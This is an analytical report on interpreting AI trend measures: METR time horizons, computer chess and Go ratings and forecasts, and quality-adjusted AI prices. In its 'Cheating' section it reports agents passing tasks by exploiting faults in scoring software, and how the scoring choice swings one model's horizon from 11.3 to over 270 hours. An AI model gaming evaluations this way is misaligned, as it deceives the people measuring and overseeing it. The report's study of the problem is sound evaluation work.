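Very few tasks are long enough to test the best agents. The 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which would inflate the best models' horizons.

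Even between one and four hours, the original suite had only 14 tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours but had a horizon of only 59 minutes, because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours.

*Time Horizon 1.1* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by resampling the tasks, so they reflect how much the result might have differed with other tasks of the same kind. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so the errors are partly shared, and METR therefore trusts the slope of the trend more than any single estimate.

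METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. It added the warning on 8 May 2026, along with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on its chart. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the software business, excludes models above 16 hours from its trend for the same reason. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the curve beyond that point depends entirely on its assumed shape. An agent that passed every task would have an infinite horizon, much as a perfect benchmark score has infinite log-odds.

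### Cheating

An agent can pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring software. METR searches for these cases with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious attempts. The reviewers still have to decide how to count a cheating attempt.

Suppose an agent tries 16-hour tasks ten times. It passes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 0.6, the corresponding time horizons are 3.9, 16 and 66 hours. A shallower slope spreads these estimates further apart, because a given change in the success rate then moves the 50% point further.

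The differences were even larger for a real model. In a June 2026 post, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR does not consider the figures robust, and the two higher ones are far beyond the longest task in the suite. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days, so a trend that includes this model depends heavily on how cheating is scored.

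### Comparing agents with people

People also fail long tasks, so requiring 50% success at every length might be stricter than requiring human performance. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another LessWrong post, fits a success curve to METR's human attempts and finds the task length where the human and agent curves cross. Up to that length, the agent is more reliable than the people METR tested. GPT-5's crossing point was 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. The crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

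The difference comes largely from the way the measure works. If the agent has horizon h and slope b, and the people have horizon H and slope B, the curves cross at length t, where:

ln t = (b ln h − B ln H) / (b − B)

As the agent's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point t grows without limit. Suppose the humans have a horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.5, and the agent's horizon stays at two hours. If the agent's slope falls from 1.0 to 0.6, the crossing point rises from 2.7 to 8.4 hours. The agent has improved on long tasks, but its success on 15-minute tasks has dropped from 89% to 78%. This measure can therefore grow rapidly while the 50% horizon stays the same.

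The human attempts are also a weak standard. METR thinks its participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks, and the fitted curve puts their chance of completing a 16-hour task at only 22%. The post's author acknowledges this and suggests that stronger human results would delay the date when agents overtake people at every task length, from about September 2026 to April 2027 in the most demanding case. The measure is a reasonable way to estimate when agents will become more reliable than people, but its doubling time is weak evidence of how fast the agents themselves are improving.

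### Horizon and capability

With METR's correction, the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger gain in minutes than all earlier progress combined. The same gain is 1.3 doublings, or about 8 percentage points on a suite whose task lengths are evenly spread on a log scale, which seems like a normal improvement between versions.

METR doesn't claim that doubling an agent's horizon makes it twice as useful. Someone working with the better agent may have to step in half as often, but each failure involves more code and takes longer to sort out. In the discussion on LessWrong, a METR researcher informally guessed that doubling the horizon might speed up work by only about 1.2 times on tasks much longer than the horizon. METR says a proper estimate would require detailed records of how people spend their time working with agents.

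High reliability is even harder to infer. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. Almost none of them could be faulty, because a 2% fault rate would make every model's 99% horizon appear to be zero.

### Other domains and messier work

Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but METR found that horizons for tasks that require using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. If horizons for visual computer use grew at the same rate as those for software, doubling every seven months, a 40- to 100-fold gap would put them about three to four years behind. METR found similar exponential trends across several domains, which gives this reasoning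 some support.

In other domains, human time hardly predicts success, so a horizon means little. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships between the two for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's success, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some tasks that are quick for AI would take people an extremely long time, while simple spatial reasoning can be the opposite.

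Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier work and involve no other people. METR's researchers rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. However, even the messier half consisted of tasks that software could score. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

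The unit becomes unclear at the lengths that interest forecasters most. The original paper extended the trend to one month of work, or 167 hours. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues and regular feedback, while METR's tasks involve neither. METR says there is no right answer to whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace a person entirely or would still need a manager's usual feedback. METR can't settle this with its existing tasks, so anyone forecasting a one-month horizon also has to specify what a one-month task is.

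### Applying historical forecast errors

A forecaster can apply Farmer and Lafond's random walk to the logarithm of the horizon, but some of the departures from the trend in METR's series are measurement errors, not lasting shocks. If each horizon were typically off by a factor of 1.5, independently of the others, the measured change between two models would typically be off by a factor of 1.8, even if progress were perfectly smooth. Treating that error as volatility would make long forecasts look too uncertain, because measurement errors don't build up from year to year. An error shared by all the models could make forecasts look too certain. For example, if the whole task suite favoured the skills developers are training, the points would stay close to a straight line, but the trend could be wrong for other kinds of work.

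## Reading a strength rating: computer chess and Go

METR's time horizons cover less than a decade of AI models. Computers have played full games of chess since the 1950s, so chess and Go provide the longest records of AI capability. These records also go back far enough to compare forecasts with what happened.

### From rating gaps to odds

Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the formula that turns a gap in Elo ratings into an expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. For a player rated x points above an opponent:

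expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

If x is 200, then 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. Players gain rating points when they score more than expected and lose points when they score less. Dividing the expected score by the opponent's expected score gives the odds, which simplify to 10^(x/400).

| Rating gap | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
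| 120 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

Adding rating gaps multiplies the odds. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 points above C, each gap implies odds of 10 to 1, so A should outscore C by 100 to 1.

The Bradley-Terry model expresses the same idea without logarithms. Each player has a strength, S = 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, and the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. Unlike a rating, strength has a doubling time because it has a true zero, which would be the strength of a player who never scores against anyone. A program that gains 50 points a year doubles its odds against any fixed opponent every 2.4 years, so a straight line on a chart of ratings means exponential growth in odds. The same conversion failed for the ECI because its unit is arbitrary. It works for game ratings because the results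 of games fix the unit, so a gap of 120 points always means odds of 2 to 1.

These are odds of scoring points, which differ from odds of winning when games can be drawn. A 76% score could come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses.

The model also assumes that odds multiply correctly along a chain of opponents, which is only roughly true. The LessWrong post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares a 2013 version of the chess program Stockfish with a 2021 version. They are 379 points apart on the Computer Chess Ratings List (CCRL), where they face many different programs, but 631 points apart when Stockfish versions play each other. The first gap means odds of about 9 to 1, and the second about 38 to 1. Developers who test a program only against its own earlier versions therefore tend to overstate their progress.

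### Chess ratings since the 1960s

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that in 1967 MacHack IV became the first program to play in a chess tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. In the early 1980s, Belle and Cray Blitz earned the first computer ratings above 2,200, the usual threshold for a human master. HiTech passed 2,400 in 1988. At about the same time, Deep Thought became the first program to beat a grandmaster in a regulation game and reached a rating of 2,552. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 (Internet Chess Club, 2025) and won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

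Six games are far too few to measure strength. Even the best-documented early machines played only about a dozen games against people under tournament conditions, so Regan also rated them by the quality of their moves, which he evaluated with a later program, Rybka 3. The table combines some of his estimates with the top ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against each other thousands of times on standard hardware.

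| Year | Program | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2,120 ± 490 | Quality of moves |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,180 ± 300 | Quality of moves |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | SSDF |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,780 ± 230 | Quality of moves |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2,850 ± 190 | Quality of moves |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz, on a phone | 2,905 ± 165 | Quality of moves |
| 2019 | Top of the list | 3,529 | SSDF |
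| 2020 | Top of the list | 3,558 | SSDF |
| 2024 | Top of the list | 3,586 | SSDF |

The 1984 figure, from the post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, is more than 500 points below Belle's because the Super Constellation was a consumer product and Belle had purpose-built hardware. A chart that switched from purpose-built machines to consumer ones would show a large but false drop in playing strength. Regan's method probably can't separate players rated much above 3,000, which is close to the strength of the engine that judges their moves.

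Chess programs improved at a fairly steady rate. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, puts the rate at about 50 points a year over four decades, and Thompson and colleagues put it at 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump in the SSDF record from 1984 to 2018 as large as ten years of normal progress. The largest, in 2008, equaled four years. This evidence is less independent than it seems, because Grace and AI Impacts both took SSDF data from Wikipedia. Our World in Data (2024) also uses SSDF ratings, copied by hand from a Chess.com video for the years up to 2019.

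The 2008 jump shows how much a rating list depends on its maintainers' choices. That year the SSDF moved to computers with faster processors, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Rybka 3 took the lead at the same time. Two other lists also jumped without changing their hardware, so Grace concludes that the new software and the new computers each contributed. On one of those lists, every leading program then fell by about 200 points in early 2012. The programs can't have become worse, so the maintainers probably changed their method.

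Grace found almost no progress in chess programs from 2008 to 2013, but Stockfish gained 379 points from 2013 to 2021, or 47 a year, close to the rate before 2008. A forecaster looking only at the five slow years could easily have concluded that chess programs had reached their limit.

The latest figures look more like a real slowdown. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that the top SSDF rating rose by 53 points a year from 1984 to July 2020, when it stood at 3,558. By November 2024 it had gained only 28 more points, whereas the old rate would have added more than 200. Adrien (2024), on the website Techno-Science, nevertheless describes the 2024 rating as an extension of the linear trend. The programs' improvement may have slowed, or the scale may have stopped registering it.

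### How much came from hardware

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Each extra level multiplies the number of positions, so searching it in the same time requires a computer that is faster by a roughly constant factor, which one 1991 estimate put at six. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built Belle, measured how much an extra level raises a program's rating by playing copies of the program against each other at different search depths. Each extra level added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. A sixfold increase in speed is about 2.6 doublings, so the gain was about 77 points per doubling.

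Estimates made in other ways come out close to that:

| Evidence | Reported gain | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Belle against itself | 200 for about six times the speed | 77 |
| Deep Blue team's planning | 200 for ten times the speed | 60 |
| Robert Hyatt's tests of his program Crafty | 80 for twice the speed | 80 |
| Thompson and colleagues, 31 programs | 242 for ten times the compute | 73 |
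| Stockfish, 2013 version | 189 for eight times the compute | 63 |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear gains in performance require exponential growth in computing power, and contrast this with the power laws that economists usually assume. The contrast depends on measuring performance in rating points. Tenfold compute adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by 4, so the odds grow as compute to the power 0.6. Measured by odds, performance follows a power law with diminishing returns, as in the economists' models.

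The rating gain per level of search also shrinks as programs improve. Ken Thompson found that gains slowed above a rating of 2,000 and a depth of seven levels, and a follow-up with Joe Condon confirmed the slowdown. But between 1978 and 1989, each level that hardware added still came with about 200 points, although the best programs were already above 2,000. Grace notes that if hardware alone had produced those gains, software would have contributed nothing for a decade, which is implausible. More likely, better software made up for the falling returns to search, keeping the combined trend straight.

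Researchers disagree about how much of the total progress came from hardware. Grace attributes about half of it to hardware but calls the estimates very noisy. Hyatt found that a new version of Crafty was 360 points better than the 1995 version on the same computer. Computers had meanwhile become about 1,000 times faster, which is ten doublings, or 800 points at 80 points per doubling. Using these figures, brainwagon's *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* attributes two thirds of the progress to hardware. This share is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that the last doubling added as many points as the first.

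The post on Stockfish attributes 30–50% of progress from 2013 to 2021 to hardware. Eight times the compute gave the old version 189 points, which is 50% of the post's lower figure for the total gain (379 points) and 30% of its higher one (631). But the 379 points come from the CCRL, which compares programs on equivalent hardware, so they are a gain from software alone. Adding the 189 points from hardware gives a total of 568, of which hardware supplied a third. Counting in doublings of compute gives a similar share. The old version needed 32 times the compute to match the new one, so software was worth five doublings and faster processors three, or 38% of the total.

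Thompson and colleagues report the largest role for hardware, finding that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings. That figure is the R² of a regression on compute alone, and because software improved over the same decades, the regression also attributes some of software's gains to compute. Thompson and colleagues respond that engineers had already shown by experiment that more computing improves play, but those experiments don't show that hardware caused 88% of the improvement. Matches that hold either the program or the computer fixed are better evidence, and for recent decades they put hardware's share somewhere between a third and two thirds.

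Even in a perfect experiment, it would be hard to separate the effects of hardware and software completely, because some software is only practical on certain hardware. A chessboard has 64 squares, so 64-bit processors allowed programs to store the location of every pawn in a single number and update it in a couple of steps. Programmers had discussed this method since the late 1950s.

### Go from beginner to champion

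Go was much harder than chess for computers. After each player has moved once, there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go. It is also hard to tell who is winning partway through a game of Go. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and programs had passed human beginners by 1987. They took another 30 years to pass the best humans.

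Go players measure strength in handicap stones, the number of extra stones a weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu, for beginners, down to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan, with roughly one stone between neighbouring ranks. Programs gained about one stone a year for three decades, but unevenly. In one contest against young trainee professionals, the programs' handicap dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point it stayed the same for three years.

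Go programs changed methods twice. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, because the programs could not use the extra speed to search deeper the way chess programs did. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many games from the current position, partly at random, and spends more time on the moves that lead to more wins. Programs no longer needed a good rule for judging unfinished games, and more computing power helped again. From late 2014 programmers added neural networks trained to suggest moves and judge positions.

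AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, combined the networks with tree search. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. The original AlphaGo had started by learning from human games, but AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It also merged the original's two networks into one (World Economic Forum, 2017). AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke Jie. By the Elo formula, this is a gain of 363 points in five months, or more than four years of progress at the average rate of 84 points a year that Thompson and colleagues found for Go.

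Part of AlphaGo's lead came from a sudden increase in resources. Just before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the smallest version tested, which used one graphics processor, was only slightly better than the best earlier programs. The largest used 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors. Adding hardware raised the same program's rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, a gain equal to roughly ten years of average progress. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while individuals, pairs or small university groups had written most earlier programs.

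### Would a trend line have given the date?

A contest at the end of 1997 allows a rough hindcast of when a Go program would reach top professional strength. Three trainee professionals each gave the leading program, Handtalk, 11 extra stones. One won and two lost, which computer-go.info takes as evidence that Handtalk played at about 6 kyu. The site treats the top professional rank as equal to amateur 9 dan, which is 14 stones higher. At one stone a year, a program would have reached that level at the end of 2011, a little over four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The hindcast uses some hindsight, because the rate of one stone a year comes from data up to 2013.

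In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita published a forecast that extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years. Brundage counts this as one year off, though the error is two years if the test is beating the top-ranked player. An extrapolation made before 2015 could therefore have come close to the right date, but its accuracy depended on when it was made. The best programs' ranks on the main Go server rose more slowly after 2011, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the forecast a year before AlphaGo.

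The trend also could not have shown how the programs would reach that strength. Any extrapolation made in 1997 depended on tree search and neural-network methods that Go programmers did not yet have.

### Other forecasts and their outcomes

The table lists Yamashita's forecast alongside others. Regan's history includes the 1968 and 1990 chess forecasts, Thompson and colleagues quote the 1997 Go forecast, and Brundage collected the later Go forecasts. The 2006 forecast comes from a programmer's blog, Coding Horror (*Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*), whose author later admitted that the forecast was completely wrong.

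| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1968 | David Levy, chess master | No computer will beat him in a match by 1978 | Correct |
| 1990 | Hans Berliner and colleagues, HiTech | Deeper search without more chess knowledge won't reach championship level in the foreseeable future | Deep Blue won in seven years, with more of both |
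| 1990 | Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, Deep Thought | Searching 14 or 15 levels will give a rating of 3,400 | Deep Blue searched about 13 levels and rated roughly 2,700 to 2,850 |
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | Go may take a hundred years or more | 19 years |
| 2006 | Coding Horror | Better hardware and software will bring few further gains in chess | Several hundred points since |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Superhuman Go in four years | Five or six years |
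| 2015 | Michael Bowling, games researcher | Superhuman Go in at most five years | One or two years |

Berliner's and Hsu's teams had similar evidence about search depth but drew opposite conclusions. Hsu's figure of 3,400 matches a constant gain of 200 points per level, since Deep Thought II was rated near 2,700 at 11 levels and three and a half more levels would add 700 points. At that rate, Deep Blue would have reached about 3,100 at 13 levels. The estimates above put it at least 250 points lower, which fits the evidence that each new level adds less than the one before.

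Extrapolating ratings over time would have done better than either. Estimates from the 1990s and later range from 40 to 50 points a year. At that rate, a program rated 2,552 in 1989 would have passed 2,800 in 1994 or 1995, when only Kasparov had reached that level. Deep Blue won two or three years later. Unlike Hsu's line, which covered only search depth, the time trend also includes the software improvements and larger budgets that usually accompany deeper search.

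The forecasts based on data were off by a few years, while Simon and Newell's was 29 years too early and Hut's was about 80 years too late. This is weak evidence in favour of trend lines because there are so few cases, and people remember striking errors and successes better than ordinary forecasts. Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, expected the milestone to take another decade or more, so expertise in the game did not guarantee an accurate forecast.

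The date is also less definite than it appears in the table. Kasparov drew a six-game match with another program in 2003, and Grace says the superhuman period in chess had lasted at least 14 years by 2020, which puts its start around 2006. Whether a forecast of "superhuman chess" was right can therefore depend on the definition used, since the possible dates span nearly a decade.

### Drifting ratings and drawn games

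The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating would not change its predictions. Ratings on a list can therefore drift up or down even if nobody's play changes. FIDE, the international chess federation, once required men to reach 2,205 to enter its list. According to ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, FIDE lowered the threshold in steps from 1993, eventually to 1,000, and raised it to 1,400 in 2024. It also gave 100 points to almost every woman on the list in 1987. An old program can still play, unlike a retired champion, so testers can check for drift by matching it against new programs.

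Humans and computers are now rated in separate pools. Thompson and colleagues put Stockfish 665 points above the highest human rating ever, which would mean odds of about 46 to 1 in Stockfish's favor. But Stockfish earned its rating against other programs, and people almost never play top programs in rated games, so nobody has tested those odds.

Draws are a more basic problem. Most experts think chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and the best programs make so few mistakes that they now draw nearly every game they start from the normal position. Regan shows that these draws put a ceiling on ratings. If a program draws a share d of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest, it scores an average of d/2 points per game, and the perfect player's rating is higher by 400 × log₁₀((1 − d/2) / (d/2)) points.

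| Games drawn against perfect play | Perfect player's lead |
|---|---|
| 10% | 512 points |
| 50% | 191 points |
| 90% | 35 points |
| 98% | 7 points |

Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, guesses that the ceiling is near 4,000. If so, the program with the top SSDF rating, 3,586, could draw about 17% of its games against perfect play. One of his readers had put the ceiling at 3,700 to 3,800, based on how the share of draws rose with ratings and thinking time, which would mean drawing about 45–68%. Neither is a careful estimate, and much of Friedel's article is a conversation with ChatGPT. But any ceiling in this range would help explain why the top SSDF rating has risen so little since 2020.

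To tell the best programs apart, testers start games from openings that give one side an advantage. Suppose the stronger of two programs wins 4 games out of 100 from the normal position and draws the rest. It scores 52%, a lead of 14 rating points. From the unbalanced openings, with the programs taking turns on the better side, it might win 30, draw 60 and lose 10, which is a score of 60% and a lead of 70 points. The gap is five times as large, though neither program has changed. The rating scale defines its unit by the odds of winning, and those odds depend on which openings the testers choose, much as a benchmark score depends on the choice of questions.

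Go should remain useful as a measure for longer than chess. Regan notes that its games last over a hundred moves per player and that a tiny margin separates a win from a loss, so small differences in skill have more chances to decide a game.

### Games as a precedent for AI trends

Converting ratings to odds allows a comparison with the historical record. Chess's gain of 50 points a year is a drift of 0.29 a year in the natural logarithm of odds, and Go's 84 points a year is a drift of 0.48. In Farmer and Lafond's data, solar modules improved at 0.10 a year and transistors at 0.50, so neither game was unusually fast. For a technology with chess's drift, their fitted line predicts yearly fluctuations of about 0.24, or 42 points. AI Impacts describes progress on the SSDF list as very regular, apart from a jump of around 200 points in 2008.

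For forecasters, the most useful evidence is that both trends continued through changes of method. Chess programs moved from special-purpose chips to ordinary processors and later to neural networks, and the main technique in Go programs changed twice. Studies of single techniques, such as deeper search, found diminishing returns while the best ratings kept rising. Even if today's language models are reaching the limits of their current training methods, those limits may therefore be a poor guide to the trend in the best results.

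But games, unlike most work, have fixed rules and clear results, so a program can play itself as often as its developers' computing power allows and learn from each outcome. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely this way. There is no comparable signal of whether a legal brief or a business plan is good. Leaderboards that rate chatbots with the Elo formula have to use people's votes instead, so their ratings predict which answer voters will prefer. The voters and their questions also change over time.

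Chess and Go are also only two series, and people choose them as examples knowing that the programs eventually won. Grace's report partly corrects for this by covering other fields. In competitions, programs for solving logic puzzles improved by about 5–15% a year, with very uneven gains from one problem to the next. Grace also cites a researcher who thought in 2012 that progress in speech transcription was levelling off with 20–50% of words in conversation still wrong. By 2016, Brundage was listing speech recognition among the areas where AI had passed human performance on some measures. A less selective sample would therefore include slower and less regular trends than those of chess and Go, as well as temporary plateaus.

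## Reading falling prices and training costs

Prices are easier to compare with the historical record than ratings or benchmark scores, because Farmer and Lafond's series were also in money, which has a true zero. But quality is hard to hold constant. A tonne of aluminium is much the same product in any year, whereas a newer model can do far more with a million tokens than an older one. Measuring how fast AI is getting cheaper therefore requires estimating what the same quality of AI cost at each date.

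### Time trends and experience curves for AI

As a formula, the time-trend model is p = p₀ × e^(−gt), where g is the yearly rate of decline. The experience curve replaces time with cumulative output, Q:

p = aQ^(−b)

Here a is the price of the first unit and b sets how steeply the price falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the price by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

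Suppose the price of AI of a fixed quality falls fivefold a year while the cumulative number of tokens sold grows tenfold a year. Then b is ln 5 / ln 10, or 0.70, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.70), or about 38%. The table shows this market for three years, after which growth in cumulative tokens sold slows to threefold a year.

| Year | Cumulative output | Price, time trend | Price, experience curve |
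|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 10 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | 100 | $4 | $4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 4 | 3,000 | $0.16 | $0.37 |
| 5 | 9,000 | $0.03 | $0.17 |
| 6 | 27,000 | $0.006 | $0.08 |

As Sahal's argument implies, the two models give identical prices for the first three years, so data from those years can't distinguish them. By year six, their forecasts differ by a factor of 12.

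The learning rate also depends heavily on how fast output grows, so a reliable estimate for AI requires reliable volume data. If cumulative output had grown threefold a year, the same fivefold price fall would imply a learning rate of 64%. If it had grown a hundredfold, the learning rate would be 21%, close to the 23% for solar modules.

No one seems to have soundly fitted an experience curve to token volumes. Companies publish their prices but not complete records of how many tokens they sell. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found no public figures on spending by model covering January 2025 to July 2026, and had 2025 usage data for only 56 models, from the marketplace OpenRouter. Even with complete records, a token would be an unstable unit of output, because reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Causation also runs both ways, since customers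 buy more tokens when the price falls.

Chip sales could stand in for output. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. With a fixed learning rate, a slowdown of that size would roughly halve the logarithmic rate at which prices fall, for example by slowing the decline from 13-fold a year to 3.7-fold. Such a change could distinguish the two models. But chip sales are an imperfect measure of output, because better software gets more tokens out of each chip and developers use many chips for training. The price estimates for different years also come from methods too different to show whether the decline slowed.

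### Following the cheapest model that reaches a score

The simplest way to hold quality constant is to pick a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. In 2025 Epoch AI did this on six benchmarks, using the scores of well-known models as milestones. Depending on the milestone, the price of reaching it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year.

One milestone was GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science with four options per question. That is a very low milestone, only eight percentage points above guessing. The cheapest model that matched it cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. Epoch AI's fitted line gives a 40-fold fall per year, while the first and last prices alone give a 27-fold fall per year.

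The 900-fold figure appears to come from GPT-4o's score on the same test. The lowest price for that score fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $2.19 in September and $0.12 in December, when Microsoft released a small model called Phi 4. That is a 63-fold fall in seven months, and the yearly figure extends the same pace for another five. Calculated from the first and last prices, the yearly fall is about 1,160-fold with Phi 4 and 29-fold without it.

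Epoch AI has since become more cautious about these figures. Its article *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes in a footnote that the earlier analysis did not account for reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to developers training for the benchmarks. The article's own estimate is very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

### From price per token to cost per task

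A price per token can mislead in either direction, because models differ in how many tokens they use. In an example from Epoch AI, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 but only 5 million with GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, in December. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 but the cost fell only by a factor of about 3, so the price per token almost tripled even though the work became cheaper. The opposite often happens with models that reason at length, which can have a low price per token but use so many tokens that the total cost is high.

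Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then fitted this equation to data from April 2024 to November 2025:

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. The main results use only the best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The table gives the yearly fall in cost as a factor, so 5.3 means the cost fell to less than a fifth of its level a year earlier.

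| Benchmark | Best-value models | 90% interval | All models | Best-value open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | 1.6 | – |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. The software estimate is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes rising costs.

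*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) also measures the cost of reaching a given score, using five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, Roodman looks for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit. From 2023, the cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

A single example can show a much faster fall than the average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats the report's comparison of two OpenAI models that scored about 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, o3 cost about $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.0004. This 725-fold fall is equivalent to at least 80-fold a year, compared with the 13-fold average.

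### Adjusting every price for quality

Statistical agencies usually want the price of a whole market, not only its cheapest corner. The standard approach is a matched-model index, which follows each product's own price from month to month. It works badly for AI, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore built a hedonic index, which uses a regression to separate changes in price from changes in quality:

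ln p = α + βθ + δₜ

Here θ is a model's capability, estimated from 64 benchmarks with a formula much like the ECI's. The coefficient β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model in the same month, and δₜ is the price level in month t for a given capability. The change in δ equals the change in average log price minus β times the change in average capability.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in natural logarithms, or 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. The average listed price per token rose slightly. The whole quality-adjusted fall came from improvement in the models on sale, so it is critical to measure that improvement well.

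The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when several new models entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall. Zhu warns that a rate fitted to such a short and uneven period can't support a forecast.

*The Price of Intelligence* also estimates how the price of a completed task changed, and finds no reliable evidence of a fall. All twelve of its intervals for the trend include zero. But Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's report. The paper therefore could not measure the trend, and its result doesn't show that the cost of tasks stayed the same.

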